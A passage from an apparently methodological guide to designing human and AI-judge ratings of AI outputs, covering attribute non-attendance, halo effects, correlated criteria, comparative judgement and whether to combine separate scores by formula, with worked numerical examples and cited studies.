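Some of this decline is automatic, because people have more chances to miss something in a longer table. If they missed each attribute independently, the results for eight attributes would imply a miss rate of about 8% per attribute. At that rate, 78% of people would have seen all three attributes in the shortest tables, but 94% did. So the miss rate per attribute also rose, from about 2% with three attributes to 8% with eight.

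The sharpest drop came between four attributes and five, but the researchers also introduced realistic product labels at that point, which added a lot of text, so the drop isn't good evidence for a limit of four. For a safety reviewer, the most worrying result may be that up to 31% of participants never looked at the warning on a label.

In interviews, most participants said that every attribute was potentially relevant to their decision, but eye-tracking showed that many had not looked at some of them. Only 10 of the 32 participants missed the same number of attributes in every choice. This variation is a problem for models that assign each person one fixed set of attributes for the whole survey.

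Eye-tracking also seems to find less non-attendance than modelling does. Participants in Spinks and Mortimer's study missed less than half an attribute per choice on average, while most people in Yegoryan and colleagues' studies left out two or three of six. The products and tables differed, but much of the gap may arise because people can read an attribute and then give it no weight. Conversely, someone may infer an attribute without looking at it, as when a shopper assumes that a well-known brand is expensive.

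The count also depends on how many fixations, or brief pauses of the eyes on one spot, qualify as looking at an attribute. Spinks and Mortimer required one, while earlier research described by Yegoryan and colleagues required two. Yegoryan and colleagues' own results favour combining the methods. The longer people looked at an attribute, the more likely they were to use it, though their choices alone showed the general pattern fairly well.

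### Showing fewer differences at a time

One way to reduce the work in each choice without dropping attributes from the survey is to use partial profiles, which show only some of the attributes each time. *Patient preferences for inflammatory bowel disease treatments*, the plan for a global survey, has 14 attributes but shows 4 in each choice. In *Analysis of patients preferences in type 2 diabetes mellitus second-line drug treatment*, patients saw 5 of 8. Two attributes always appeared, and the other six rotated, three at a time. A note above the table told patients that the treatments were equal on the missing attributes, so they had no reason to guess at them.

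Both research teams used partial profiles in every choice to make the task easier, so neither study can show how much noise the method removes. The loss of information is easier to calculate. If 14 attributes appear equally often, four at a time, each appears in 29% of choices, so a survey would need 3.5 times as many choices to show each attribute as often as a full table would. Any two attributes appear together in only about one choice in 15, so the survey provides little evidence of how one affects the importance of the other.

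Another approach, attribute overlap, keeps every attribute in the table but gives the options the same value on some of them. Economists have often avoided this because they can't learn how much price matters from a choice between options with the same price. Randomly drawn conjoint tables include some overlap by chance.

*Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity* (Jonker, Donkers and colleagues, 2018) found experimentally that deliberate overlap cut the survey dropout rate by 30% and raised choice consistency by 30%. Also marking the differences with colours cut the dropout rate by 40% to 50% and raised consistency by more than 60%. In this field, consistency usually means s. If s starts at 0.7 and the value difference is 1, a 30% increase in s would raise the chance of picking the better option from 67% to 71%, and a 60% increase would raise it to 75%.

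A related experiment, *Effect of Level Overlap and Color Coding on Attribute Non-Attendance*, randomly assigned people to different versions of a survey with five attributes and estimated from their choices how many attributes they used.

| Version of the survey | Dropout rate | Attributes used, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Neither overlap nor colour | 14% | 2 |
| Either one alone | 10% | 3 |
| Both | 8% | 4 |

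The difference in dropout probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the easier versions kept some people who would otherwise have quit, and those people were presumably less keen than the rest. The number of attributes used is less certain because it comes from a model. Noisier choices make small weights harder to detect, so some of the apparent gain in attention could be reduced noise instead. Either change would help a survey designer. The finding that people used only two of five attributes also suggests that they may ignore attributes even in a short table.

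The benefits of overlap may offset the information it loses. In *Public preferences for policies promoting a healthy diet*, the two policies in each choice were equal on three of seven attributes, so each attribute differed in 4/7, or 57%, of choices if the overlap was spread evenly across attributes. When choices are far from certain, the information each one gives about the relative weights grows roughly with the square of s. If overlap raised s by 30%, each informative choice would give 1.69 times as much information, and 4/7 × 1.69 is 0.97, so the gain would almost cancel the loss. If overlap and colour together raised s by 60%, the result would be 4/7 × 2.56, a net gain of about 46%. This estimate combines figures from different surveys, so it is only a rough guide.

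Colour-coding keeps every comparison, but it can steer people. Marking an option's weak points in red suggests to the rater which differences to worry about. The healthy-diet survey used shades of purple, which earlier research had found to reduce mental burden without pushing people in a particular direction.

### Using these methods with AI outputs

A designer can't simply hide an attribute of an AI output from the rater. A form could ask about only three of ten attributes for each pair, and rotate which three, so that the rater has fewer questions to answer. But the rater would still see the tone of an answer while judging its accuracy. Reading would take just as long, and the attributes left off the form could still influence the choice.

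Overlap seems more promising. Some attributes, such as formatting, are easy to equalise because the designer can strip the headings and bold type from both answers. For others, the designer can write one answer and edit a copy, for example by changing a dose or deleting a warning. The two answers then differ in little besides the edit, so the designer can use them to test whether raters notice that fault. A developer could also generate many answers to the same question and select pairs of similar length and tone.

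All of these pairs lose some realism. Edited answers may contain faults that the system would never produce, and an edit can change more than the designer intended. For example, deleting a warning also makes the answer shorter. Selected pairs leave out cases where the safer answer is also longer and duller, a trade-off that raters will face when they judge ordinary outputs. Measuring how often people prefer one system to another requires a representative sample of pairs, including the difficult ones.

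Software can highlight the differences between two edited copies in a neutral colour, which would make a changed dose hard to miss. If the two answers were written separately, it would highlight nearly every sentence. The designer would then need a person or another AI system to mark the differences that matter, and raters may stop looking for anything left unmarked. Highlighting differences also wouldn't reveal a warning that both answers omit.

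## When attributes depend on each other

On a form with six scores, raters who give an answer a high score for accuracy often give it high scores for clarity and completeness too. A reader can't tell from the scores alone whether the answer is good in every respect or the rater based all six scores on one overall impression. A rater who skips an attribute loses little if the answer is good in every respect, but if the scores all come from one impression, the form collects much less information than it appears to.

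### Four causes of correlated scores

The attributes may be correlated in the outputs themselves. A strong model tends to write answers that are more accurate, clearer and more complete than a weak model's, so even correct scores on all three will correlate. A designer can test for this by measuring each attribute in a different way. For example, a pharmacist could count the factual errors in each answer while people who know no pharmacology score its clarity. If the answers with fewer errors are also clearer, accuracy and clarity are correlated in that set of outputs.

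Definitions may also overlap. If the painkiller answer omits a warning about kidney disease, it is both less safe and less complete, so a rater who follows the form takes marks off twice. The designer can check for overlap without any outputs by giving people the definitions and a list of single faults, and asking which attributes each fault should affect. Any fault that people regularly assign to two attributes will be counted twice. Safety has a weight of 0.25 and completeness 0.15, so a fault that takes one point off each lowers the total by 0.40. A fault that takes one point off accuracy lowers it by only 0.30, although the designer meant accuracy to matter most.

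In a halo effect, a rater's impression of one attribute, or of the whole answer, affects the other scores. Suppose each score is the sum of the attribute's real level, the rater's personal impression of the answer and some random error. The personal impression affects both scores if one rater scores accuracy and clarity, but only one of them if a different rater scores each attribute. If the correlation between accuracy and clarity scores is 0.60 with one rater and 0.35 with two, and all the scores have the same variance, personal impressions account for 25% of that variance. But this comparison can't detect a halo that the raters share, because a confident tone that impresses everyone, for example, raises both correlations.

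The value of one attribute may depend on another, as when clarity is worth little in a wrong answer to a patient. This mainly affects the overall judgement, because a careful rater could still give a clear but wrong answer 5 for clarity and 1 for accuracy. Other raters will lower the clarity score because the clarity doesn't help the patient, which makes the two scores correlate. To test whether the value of clarity depends on accuracy, the designer asks raters to choose between a clear and a muddled answer, first when both are accurate and then when both contain the same error. A change in their preference for the clear answer shows that it does.

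This last kind of dependence may not show up in the scores. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a 2015 analysis by Graham of summaries that people had scored for language quality and coverage of the source. A summary needed good language to achieve high coverage, but good language didn't make high coverage likely, so the two scores hardly correlated. A designer who looked only for correlations would have concluded that the attributes were unrelated.

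### When a weighted sum is legitimate

A weighted sum requires what decision theorists call mutual preferential independence, which is different from statistical independence. If two outputs have the same values on any one or more attributes, changing those shared values identically in both must not change which output the rater prefers. When at least three attributes matter, and under some technical assumptions, this condition guarantees that adding up a separate contribution from each attribute can reproduce the rater's order of preference.

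Attributes can correlate at 0.9 and still meet this condition, and uncorrelated attributes can break it. Suppose a rater values four versions of a medical answer as follows, because patients are more likely to follow clear advice.

| | Clear | Muddled |
|---|---|---|
| Correct dose | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong dose | 0 | 3 |

The rater prefers the clear answer when both give the correct dose, but the muddled one when both give the wrong dose. No single weight for clarity can fit both preferences, because it would have to be positive in the first case and negative in the second.

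The condition can fail even if every attribute is always desirable. Suppose clear wording adds 3 points to an accurate answer and 1 to an inaccurate one, while advice to ask a pharmacist adds 1 point to an accurate answer and 3 to an inaccurate one. A clear answer without the advice then scores 2 points higher than a muddled answer with it if both are accurate, and 2 points lower if both are inaccurate. A weighted sum can't represent both preferences, because clarity would need a larger weight than the advice in the first case and a smaller one in the second.

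When the dependence is milder, a sum over the attributes may still rank answers correctly. If an answer's value is its accuracy multiplied by its clarity, then clarity is worth less when accuracy is low. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so adding the logarithms of the two scores gives the right order, but adding the raw scores may not. For example, an answer that scores 5 for accuracy and 1 for clarity has a lower product than one that scores 2 and 3 (5 versus 6), but a higher sum (6 versus 5).

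For the case with the wrong dose, the designer can add a term for the combination. Let a be 1 for a correct dose and 0 for a wrong one, and let c be 1 for clear and 0 for muddled. Then

V = 3 + 3a − 3c + 7ac

gives exactly the four values in the table. Six attributes would need up to 15 such terms, one for each pair, before allowing for combinations of three or more. It is usually simpler to replace the two attributes with one, such as the likely harm if the patient follows the answer. The rater then has one fewer score to give but a harder judgement to make for it.

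### Counting the attributes a form really measures

To estimate how many independent attributes a set of scores contains, the analyst starts with the correlation matrix, a table of the correlation of each attribute with every other. The eigenvalues of this matrix show how much of the variation lies along each of several directions that don't correlate with each other. With n attributes there are n eigenvalues, usually written λ, and they add up to n. The effective number of dimensions is

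(λ_1 + λ_2 + … + λ_n)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + … + λ_n²)

If the attributes don't correlate at all, every eigenvalue is 1 and the result is n. If they correlate perfectly, one eigenvalue is n, the rest are zero, and the result is 1.

The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries in the correlation matrix, including the 1s on its diagonal. So the analyst can do the calculation in a spreadsheet by dividing n² by that sum. If every pair of attributes has the same correlation r, the formula simplifies to

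n / (1 + (n − 1)r²)

For six scores that all correlate at 0.7, this is 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.49), or about 1.7.

| Correlation between every pair | Six scores | Twelve scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

When the attributes on a rating form have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, doubling the length of the form adds almost nothing. The effective number of independent attributes can't exceed 1/0.7², or about two, however many the designer adds.

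Scores on real mark sheets can overlap this much. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, analysed practice essays for a Brazilian school examination, which human markers had scored on five competencies. The five scores had an average correlation of 0.64, so by this formula they carried at most 1.9 dimensions. Sunkavalli warns that such raw correlations mostly reflect real differences in ability and are not in themselves evidence of halo. Pupils who write well tend to score well on all five competencies.

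In *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (Pham, Manakhimova et al., 2026), German speakers rated summaries and machine translations on about 20 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "precise" and "vague". The researchers then removed pairs that were redundant or not specific enough, leaving eight for each kind of text. They grouped the eight into four factors, or sets of scales that vary together. The largest factor accounted for 53% of the variation for translations and 54% for summaries. Because one factor accounts for so much of the variation, the eight scales can't have many more than three effective dimensions.

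For summaries, the largest factor combined "precise", "complete", "coherent" and "logical", which many rating forms would list as separate attributes. "Unambiguous" belonged to the largest factor for translations but formed a separate factor for summaries, so attributes that merge in one task may separate in another. Pham and colleagues also chose texts covering a wide range of quality, which tends to raise correlations between attributes because the worst texts are bad in several ways. A developer who compares two good models will probably find more dimensions than one who includes poor models.

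Careless rating can inflate the number of dimensions. Suppose six attributes truly correlate at 0.7, but half of the variation in each score is random error. The observed correlations will be about 0.35, and the formula will give 3.7 dimensions instead of 1.7. If raters guessed every score, it would give about six. Analysts should therefore average several raters' scores for each output before calculating the correlations, or correct the correlations for error.

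If the correlations come from the outputs, they make the rater's work easier. Suppose six attributes count equally, the differences between outputs follow a bell curve, and a rater looks at only one attribute. This rater picks the output with the better total 63% of the time if the attributes are uncorrelated, 72% if the correlations are 0.3, and 83% if they are 0.7. This may be another reason why people who skip attributes often choose well. The shortcut fails on outputs that break the pattern, such as a well-written answer with a dangerous dose, and a safety reviewer needs to catch those outputs.

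### Overlapping names

*Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed two decades of papers from two conferences on text generation and found that 165 papers used 204 names for 71 distinct criteria. The results suggest that overlapping definitions are common. Some papers used "fluency" to mean readability, and others did the reverse. A rater whose form lists both might therefore make the same judgement twice.

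Attributes can also overlap within a single question. Howcroft and colleagues found 50 questions that each referred to between two and four criteria, and give "how grammatical and readable is this text?" as an example of the type. Raters have to do some weighing to answer such a question with a single score, and the score doesn't show how they did it. The same is true of the efficiency question that Hosseini and colleagues made by merging two others.

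The total of 71 is uncertain. When nine of the researchers independently classified the criteria in a set of ten papers, their agreement (alpha) was only 0.12. Working in pairs raised it to 0.19, and the five who agreed best with the others reached 0.25. The researchers revised their guidelines once more before producing the final count. They attribute part of the disagreement to poor explanations of criteria in the papers, and part to one researcher matching a name to several criteria where another matched it to one.

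More recent papers also use a great many criteria. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation published between 2020 and 2025. The researchers started with a scheme of 111 categories for the criteria and had to add six. They couldn't merge criteria just because the names were similar, since some of these criteria differ, such as factual correctness and factual consistency. A summary that faithfully repeats an error in its source is consistent but incorrect. Of the papers from 2025, 46% used AI judges and 43% used human raters. AI judges' scores correlated with people's on overall quality, but the correlation did not hold for narrow criteria such as fluency. Replacing human raters therefore doesn't remove the need to define the attributes.

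### Scoring each attribute in its own task

If halo arises because one person gives all the scores at once, separating the scores should reduce it. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, tested this with 100 short texts from each of three systems that turned structured data into sentences. Three crowdworkers scored each text for naturalness, informativeness and overall quality. In one version they gave all three scores in a single task, and in the other each attribute had its own task. The table shows the correlations for two of the scoring methods the researchers compared: a six-point scale and their own method, RankME, in which raters see all the texts together and give each a number relative to a reference text.

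| Scores | Method | One task | Separate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and quality | Six-point scale | 0.54 | −0.01 |
| Naturalness and quality | RankME | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| Informativeness and quality | Six-point scale | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Informativeness and quality | RankME | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Naturalness and informativeness | Six-point scale | 0.15 | −0.18 |
| Naturalness and informativeness | RankME | 0.09 | −0.08 |

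Novikova and colleagues conclude that separate tasks can minimise the correlation between criteria. The first two rows support this, but in the next two the correlation grew. The effective number of dimensions for the three scores was about 2.5 in both versions with the six-point scale, and fell from 2.4 to 2.2 with RankME. Separating the tasks changed which scores were correlated but did not increase the effective number of dimensions.

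The researchers also changed what raters saw. Raters who scored naturalness separately did not see the data that the text was meant to express, while raters who scored informativeness or quality did. The researchers suggest that this explains why informativeness and quality still correlated. It could also explain why naturalness and quality stopped correlating. Their definition of quality included fluency, so a correlation of zero with naturalness is suspiciously low. Raters who saw the data may have judged quality mostly by checking the facts.

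Agreement between raters is better evidence for separate tasks. On the six-point scale in a single task, the intraclass correlation was 0.07 for naturalness and 0.02 for quality, so the scores contained almost no shared information about the texts. The correlation of 0.54 between naturalness and quality must then have come mostly from the raters, through halo or because some people give higher scores for everything. With separate tasks, agreement on quality rose from 0.02 to 0.41 on the six-point scale and from 0.10 to 0.68 with RankME. Agreement on informativeness was already high and changed less.

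AI judges allow a cleaner test, because a judge can score each attribute in a separate call without access to its other scores. Sunkavalli tried this with six inexpensive models on the Brazilian essays. He measured halo as the correlation that remained between a judge's scores after a statistical model accounted for each essay's quality and each judge's harshness. Separate calls reduced median halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six judges. The rest may have remained because each call still began with the whole essay, and a good opening paragraph can influence any score.

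The same work shows how difficult it is to compare halo across studies. Human markers' halo was between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli fitted the model to their scores alone, but between 0.36 and 0.59 when he fitted it to human and AI scores together. His planned comparison had suggested that AI judges showed at least as much halo as people, but the joint analysis reversed this. He regards the question as unresolved.

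### Confident wording and factual errors

In a safety review, a halo effect is most dangerous when it hides factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) looked for this effect in two ways. In the first, crowdworkers marked whether outputs contained any of ten kinds of error. The same model had written some of these outputs for a different request, which made them irrelevant but should not have made them more likely to contain false statements or contradict themselves. The crowdworkers correctly marked these outputs down for relevance, and did not mark them down for repetition or formatting. But they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them, which suggests that a bad overall impression affected how they judged those attributes.

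For the second test, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer in either a cautious, uncertain style or an authoritative, persuasive one. The crowdworkers didn't see these instructions. The researchers checked a subset of the outputs to estimate the true error rates. The table excludes refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Outputs that crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Outputs that the researchers marked as factually wrong |
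|---|---|---|
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the crowdworkers reported was real, they caught only about 57% of the errors in cautious answers and 9% in authoritative ones. The researchers' percentages appear to rest on 50 to 60 outputs for each instruction, which gives a margin of error of around 10 percentage points, so they don't establish that authoritative answers contained more errors than cautious ones. But the crowdworkers reported a third as many errors in the authoritative answers as in the cautious ones, and nothing in the researchers' own checks suggests that the authoritative answers were more accurate.

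The problem occurred even though the crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google and to judge each kind of error separately where possible. They were also paying attention, since they rated answers to the wrong request lower more than 97% of the time. The study used models from 2023, including Llama 2, and current models make different errors. But the bias is in the raters' judgment, so better models won't necessarily remove it. Raters who have since learned to distrust confident chatbots might do better.

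The rating form can also create dependence. Hosking and colleagues asked one group to check for errors before giving an overall score, and another group to give only an overall score. In almost every case, the first group's overall scores correlated more strongly with the errors than the second group's did. Using those correlations to estimate how much raters care about each error would partly measure the effect of the form.

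### Changing one attribute at a time

Conjoint studies draw attributes at random so that they don't vary together. With AI outputs, the closest equivalent is to rewrite an answer so that only one attribute changes, then compare how people respond to the versions. Rewriting also avoids the masking that can occur when a conjoint table leaves out a related attribute, because raters see the whole answer every time.

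Suppose a designer writes four versions of a medical answer, combining a correct or wrong dose with clear or muddled wording. Some raters score each version for accuracy. Others choose between two versions with the same dose, one clear and one muddled.

| Dose | Accuracy score, clear version | Accuracy score, muddled version | Share who choose the clear version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.6 | 4.0 | 80% |
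| Wrong | 3.0 | 2.4 | 35% |

The designer made clear wording equally common in both rows, so real covariation can't explain any link between the scores. Clear wording raised the accuracy score by 0.6 at the same dose, which points to halo or an overlapping definition. To find out which, the designer can ask a new group to score only whether the statements are true. If the 0.6 difference disappears, the overlapping definition probably caused it, and if it remains, halo is more likely.

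The last column shows that the value of clarity depends on accuracy. If raters used a weighted sum, both shares should be the same, because the two versions in each pair differ only in clarity. On average, 57.5% of people choose the clear version, which would wrongly suggest that clarity hardly matters. If both shares had been 80%, the designer would need the accuracy scores to tell whether raters liked clear wording even in a wrong answer or hadn't noticed that the dose was wrong.

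Detecting smaller effects takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between shares of 60% and 50%, the designer needs nearly 400 choices for each share. Testing all 15 pairs of six attributes this way would take more than 11,000 choices, so it makes sense to test only pairs where there is reason to expect dependence, such as accuracy and clarity.

The hardest part is changing only one attribute. The second test by Hosking and colleagues took this approach, though they had the models write new answers instead of editing existing ones. Asking for caution raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Crowdworkers rated answers in simple language as less assertive, so tone and complexity also changed together. Leaving out the refusals helped, but the remaining cautious answers covered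 only the requests the model had been willing to answer.

Editing a fixed text gives more control, but some attributes are tied together by meaning. Changing "this combination is safe" to "this combination may be safe" makes the tone less confident and can also turn a false statement into a defensible one. A wrong dose makes an answer both less accurate and less safe. No rewrite can separate attributes like these completely, so the designer may have to treat them as one.

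Other side effects are avoidable. If a language model does the rewriting, it should produce both versions, because comparing an original with a rewrite would also measure the effect of the model's style. A separate group of raters can then score the versions on every attribute to find out what else changed. Hosking and colleagues had such a group rate assertiveness and complexity, and found that the two were linked. Using several different edits for each attribute would also make the result less likely to depend on one odd phrase.

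For some attributes, the designer can change the question and keep the answer the same. Raters might see the same advice about painkillers under a question from a healthy patient and under one from a patient with kidney disease. The advice is less safe for the second patient. If raters also give it a lower clarity score, the drop can't be due to its wording, length or tone, because those haven't changed.

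## One overall choice or a separate score for each attribute

After choosing the attributes, a designer has to decide how to combine them. Raters can weigh them all in one overall choice between two outputs, or they can score each attribute separately and a formula can combine the scores. Psychologists have compared these two approaches for decades, mostly in admissions, hiring and medicine, and formulas usually predict later outcomes better than experts do. There is less evidence about AI text, and it is harder to interpret.

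### What an overall choice does well

Raters can make an overall choice without stating how much weight each attribute gets. Two pharmacists who disagree about whether accuracy should count for 0.30 or 0.25 may still agree on which answer they would give a patient. It also doesn't matter if one rater is harsher than another, because each only has to say which of two outputs is better.

An overall choice can also reflect qualities that nobody listed. An answer might address something odd in the question, such as a dose that suggests the patient has misread the packet, and a form with six attributes may have no place to reward that. Sadler (2008) makes a similar objection to university marking schemes in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, arguing that preset criteria don't adequately represent the full complexity of a judgement.

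But a rater who is free to count unlisted qualities can also count the wrong ones, such as a confident tone or neat headings. Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, suspected that people like overall ratings partly because they make it easier to use appealing but illegitimate criteria. When people evaluated job applicants, separate ratings generally distinguished more clearly between the most and least relevant information. Participants in all three experiments still preferred to give overall ratings, although these did worse statistically.

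### Comparative judgement in education

Education researchers have built an assessment method, comparative judgement, on overall choices. Assessors see pairs of essays or exam scripts and say which is better, and the Bradley–Terry model turns their choices into a score for each piece of work. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 comparative judgement datasets, about three-quarters of them from education. In one of the others, 142 Brazilian legislators said which of two cabinet posts their party would prefer, a question that would be hard to break down into attributes.

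To estimate reliability, the researchers split each panel at random and correlated the scores from the two halves. The median correlation was 0.79, which the Spearman–Brown formula raises to 0.88 for the full panel.

The more common estimate, scale separation reliability (SSR), needs no split. If SD² is the variance of the fitted scores and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors, then

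SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

The median SSR was 0.91. Both figures measure only the stability of the average, and the SSR can be too high. In 19 of the datasets, an algorithm chose each pair based on earlier results. The mean SSR for these was 0.92, compared with 0.85 for ordinary datasets with similar numbers of comparisons. *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* adds that the SSR may overestimate reliability when raters judge by different underlying standards, which seems likely when they weight attributes differently.

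The number of comparisons per item clearly affects reliability. Kinnear and colleagues recommend at least 20 and also report the advice from an earlier meta-analysis of 49 education datasets. The last column applies each figure to a set of 40 outputs, with each comparison counting toward two of them.

| Target SSR | Comparisons per item | Total for 40 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (earlier meta-analysis) | 10 to 14 | 200 to 280 |
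| 0.80 (Kinnear and colleagues) | 20 | 400 |
| 0.90 (earlier meta-analysis) | 26 to 37 | 520 to 740 |

Raters in the study by Feng and colleagues took a median of 127 seconds per pair. At that rate, 400 comparisons would take about 14 hours, which a panel could share.

These numbers may be too low for AI outputs, because student essays vary widely in quality. Kinnear and colleagues put the usual standard deviation of the scores between 1.5 and 3.5. With a standard deviation of 2, an essay one standard deviation better than another wins 88% of their comparisons. Suppose the true standard deviation among 40 answers from good language models is only 0.5, so that an answer one standard deviation better than another wins 62%. After 20 comparisons per answer at close to even odds, each score has an error variance of about 1/(20 × 0.25), or 0.20, while the true variance is 0.25. The SSR is then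 0.25/(0.25 + 0.20), or 0.56. Raising it to 0.80 would take about 64 comparisons per answer, or 1,280 in all.

Something similar may have happened when members of the public compared samples of coffee, ice cream and pizza. The SSR stayed below 0.8 even though each sample appeared in more than 100 comparisons. People like different foods, so their choices partly cancel out and leave the average scores close together.

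### Combining scores by formula

The classic argument for separate scoring is that people can identify what matters but are bad at combining it into an overall judgment. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, illustrates this with a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Expert doctors coded a set of features in each patient's biopsy, then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the coded features did predict survival. The comparison favours the model somewhat, since researchers fitted it to survival times while the doctors were rating severity. Still, the doctors had evidently seen useful information that their overall ratings did not reflect.

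Dawes also compared judges with formulas in five other studies. Psychologists tried to tell neurotic from psychotic patients using 11 personality scores, students predicted other students' grades from 10 measures, and an admissions committee rated applicants whom the faculty later assessed. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcome. The equal-weights formula puts all the measures on a common scale and adds them up.

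| Outcome predicted | Average judge | Formula imitating the judge | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Perhaps the most surprising result is in the middle column. Researchers fitted a weighted sum to each judge's own predictions, and the sum then predicted better than the judge. The usual explanation is that the formula keeps the judge's typical weights and removes the inconsistency from case to case. But formulas with random weights of the correct sign did about as well on average as the fitted ones, so the judges' particular weights can't have added much, and consistency seems to have mattered more.

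In the ellipse study, each ellipse's value was calculated by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness together in pairs and adding the three products. Each attribute's importance therefore depended on the others, but a plain sum of the attributes came very close to the calculated value because more of any attribute always raised it. A sum would fail badly if more of an attribute sometimes lowered the value, as greater clarity does when an answer gives the wrong dose.

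Later work supports Dawes. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and formulas used much the same information about applicants.

| Outcome predicted | Formula | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
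| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts often had information that the formula didn't use. But the formula's lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes under the strictest statistical correction, and in one sample of 38 students, the faculty's ratings correlated 0.74 with later achievement, compared with 0.54 for the formula.

Comparing AI outputs differs from these tasks because there may be no later event, like a student's grade, that shows which of two chatbot answers was better. Also, if the aim is to learn which answer people like, their overall choice is close to the outcome itself, and a formula can at best reproduce it. Dawes's argument applies more directly when raters are trying to predict something, such as whether a patient would come to harm.

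The inputs also differ. Test scores and grades exist before the judge sees them, whereas a rater has to produce the attribute scores by reading. If a halo effect has biased all six scores, a formula will combine them consistently, but the bias will remain in the result.

### Agreement when raters score separately

Dawes's table concerns validity, but separate scoring may also increase agreement between raters. The US National Institutes of Health had declined to switch to separate ratings of research proposals because nobody had compared the two methods on scientific material. *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) therefore had people at conferences rate talks either once overall or on five criteria. Separate ratings produced higher agreement in four of six sessions, and the difference was statistically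 significant in three. Agreement was also higher for posters, but not significantly.

Some of this gain may come from averaging five scores instead of using one. If each score contains as much random error as an overall rating and the errors are independent, averaging five of them cuts the error variance to a fifth. That would be a benefit, but it wouldn't mean that raters had perceived the talks more accurately.

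Separate scores don't always match choices better, either. In the 2010 study, Arkes and colleagues also had participants compare colleges in pairs. With 10 colleges, rankings built from separate ratings matched the paired comparisons more closely than overall ratings did. With 60 colleges, this advantage disappeared.

### Who chooses the weights

A formula needs weights, and people can dispute any choice of them. One reply is that the exact weights often matter little. Dawes notes that if one person counts the first of two uncorrelated attributes double and another counts the second double, their totals still correlate at 0.80.

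The same holds for the six weights in the painkiller example. If scores vary equally and independently, totals using those weights correlate at 0.90 with equally weighted totals, and the two methods pick the same winner in about 86% of pairs. They disagree mostly on close pairs, such as the two painkiller answers, which both average exactly 4.0 with equal weights. Rough weights are good enough for ranking a hundred varied outputs, but not for choosing between two that score almost the same.

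Fitting the weights to data takes more outputs of known quality than most designers will have. Dawes estimates that fitted weights start to outperform equal ones only with about 15 to 20 observations per attribute, which is 90 to 120 outputs for six attributes.

Even with equal weights, an attribute whose scores vary more has more influence on the total. If accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 and tone scores 0.3, equal weights give accuracy four times the effect of tone. Dawes avoids this by rescaling every measure to have the same spread. A designer may not want to rescale safety scores, because when almost every output is safe, rescaling would exaggerate trivial differences between outputs.

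The second reply is that separate scoring exposes disagreements about how much each attribute should count and leaves them to the people who should settle them. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to adopt a hollow-point bullet, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Each side brought in ballistics experts to argue for or against particular bullets. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman split the work between policymakers and experts. The policymakers named the attributes that mattered: the chance of stopping someone from firing back, the chance of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated bullets on each attribute without deciding how much it should count. Since the policymakers couldn't agree on weights, Hammond and Adelman weighted the three equally and found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than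 the standard one and was less likely to injure. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

Equal weighting gave two-thirds of the weight to nearly the same attribute, because the ratings for injury and for danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. For all but eight bullets, some other bullet was better on both stopping power and harm, so any sensible weights would have led to one of those eight. Reviewers of AI outputs can likewise discard every output that another one matches or beats on all attributes before they argue about weights.

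A list of attributes can omit something that matters, so the form can ask for an overall choice as well as separate scores. Raters whose choice contradicts the formula that combines the scores can then explain why. If several give the same reason, the designer has found a missing attribute. Hosking and colleagues found that filling in a list of errors can change the overall choice, so raters should make that choice first.

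### Averaging scores from different raters

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, raise a more technical objection to scoring. Averaging scores across raters makes sense only if a point means the same to each of them. A shared 0-to-100 scale doesn't ensure this, because one rater may use the whole scale and another only a small part of it.

Suppose three raters score two systems. The first gives A 90 and B 50, the second gives A 62 and B 67, and the third gives A 41 and B 46. Two of the three prefer B, but A has the higher average, 64 to 54. We can't tell from the scores whether the first rater saw a much larger difference or just likes to use extreme numbers.

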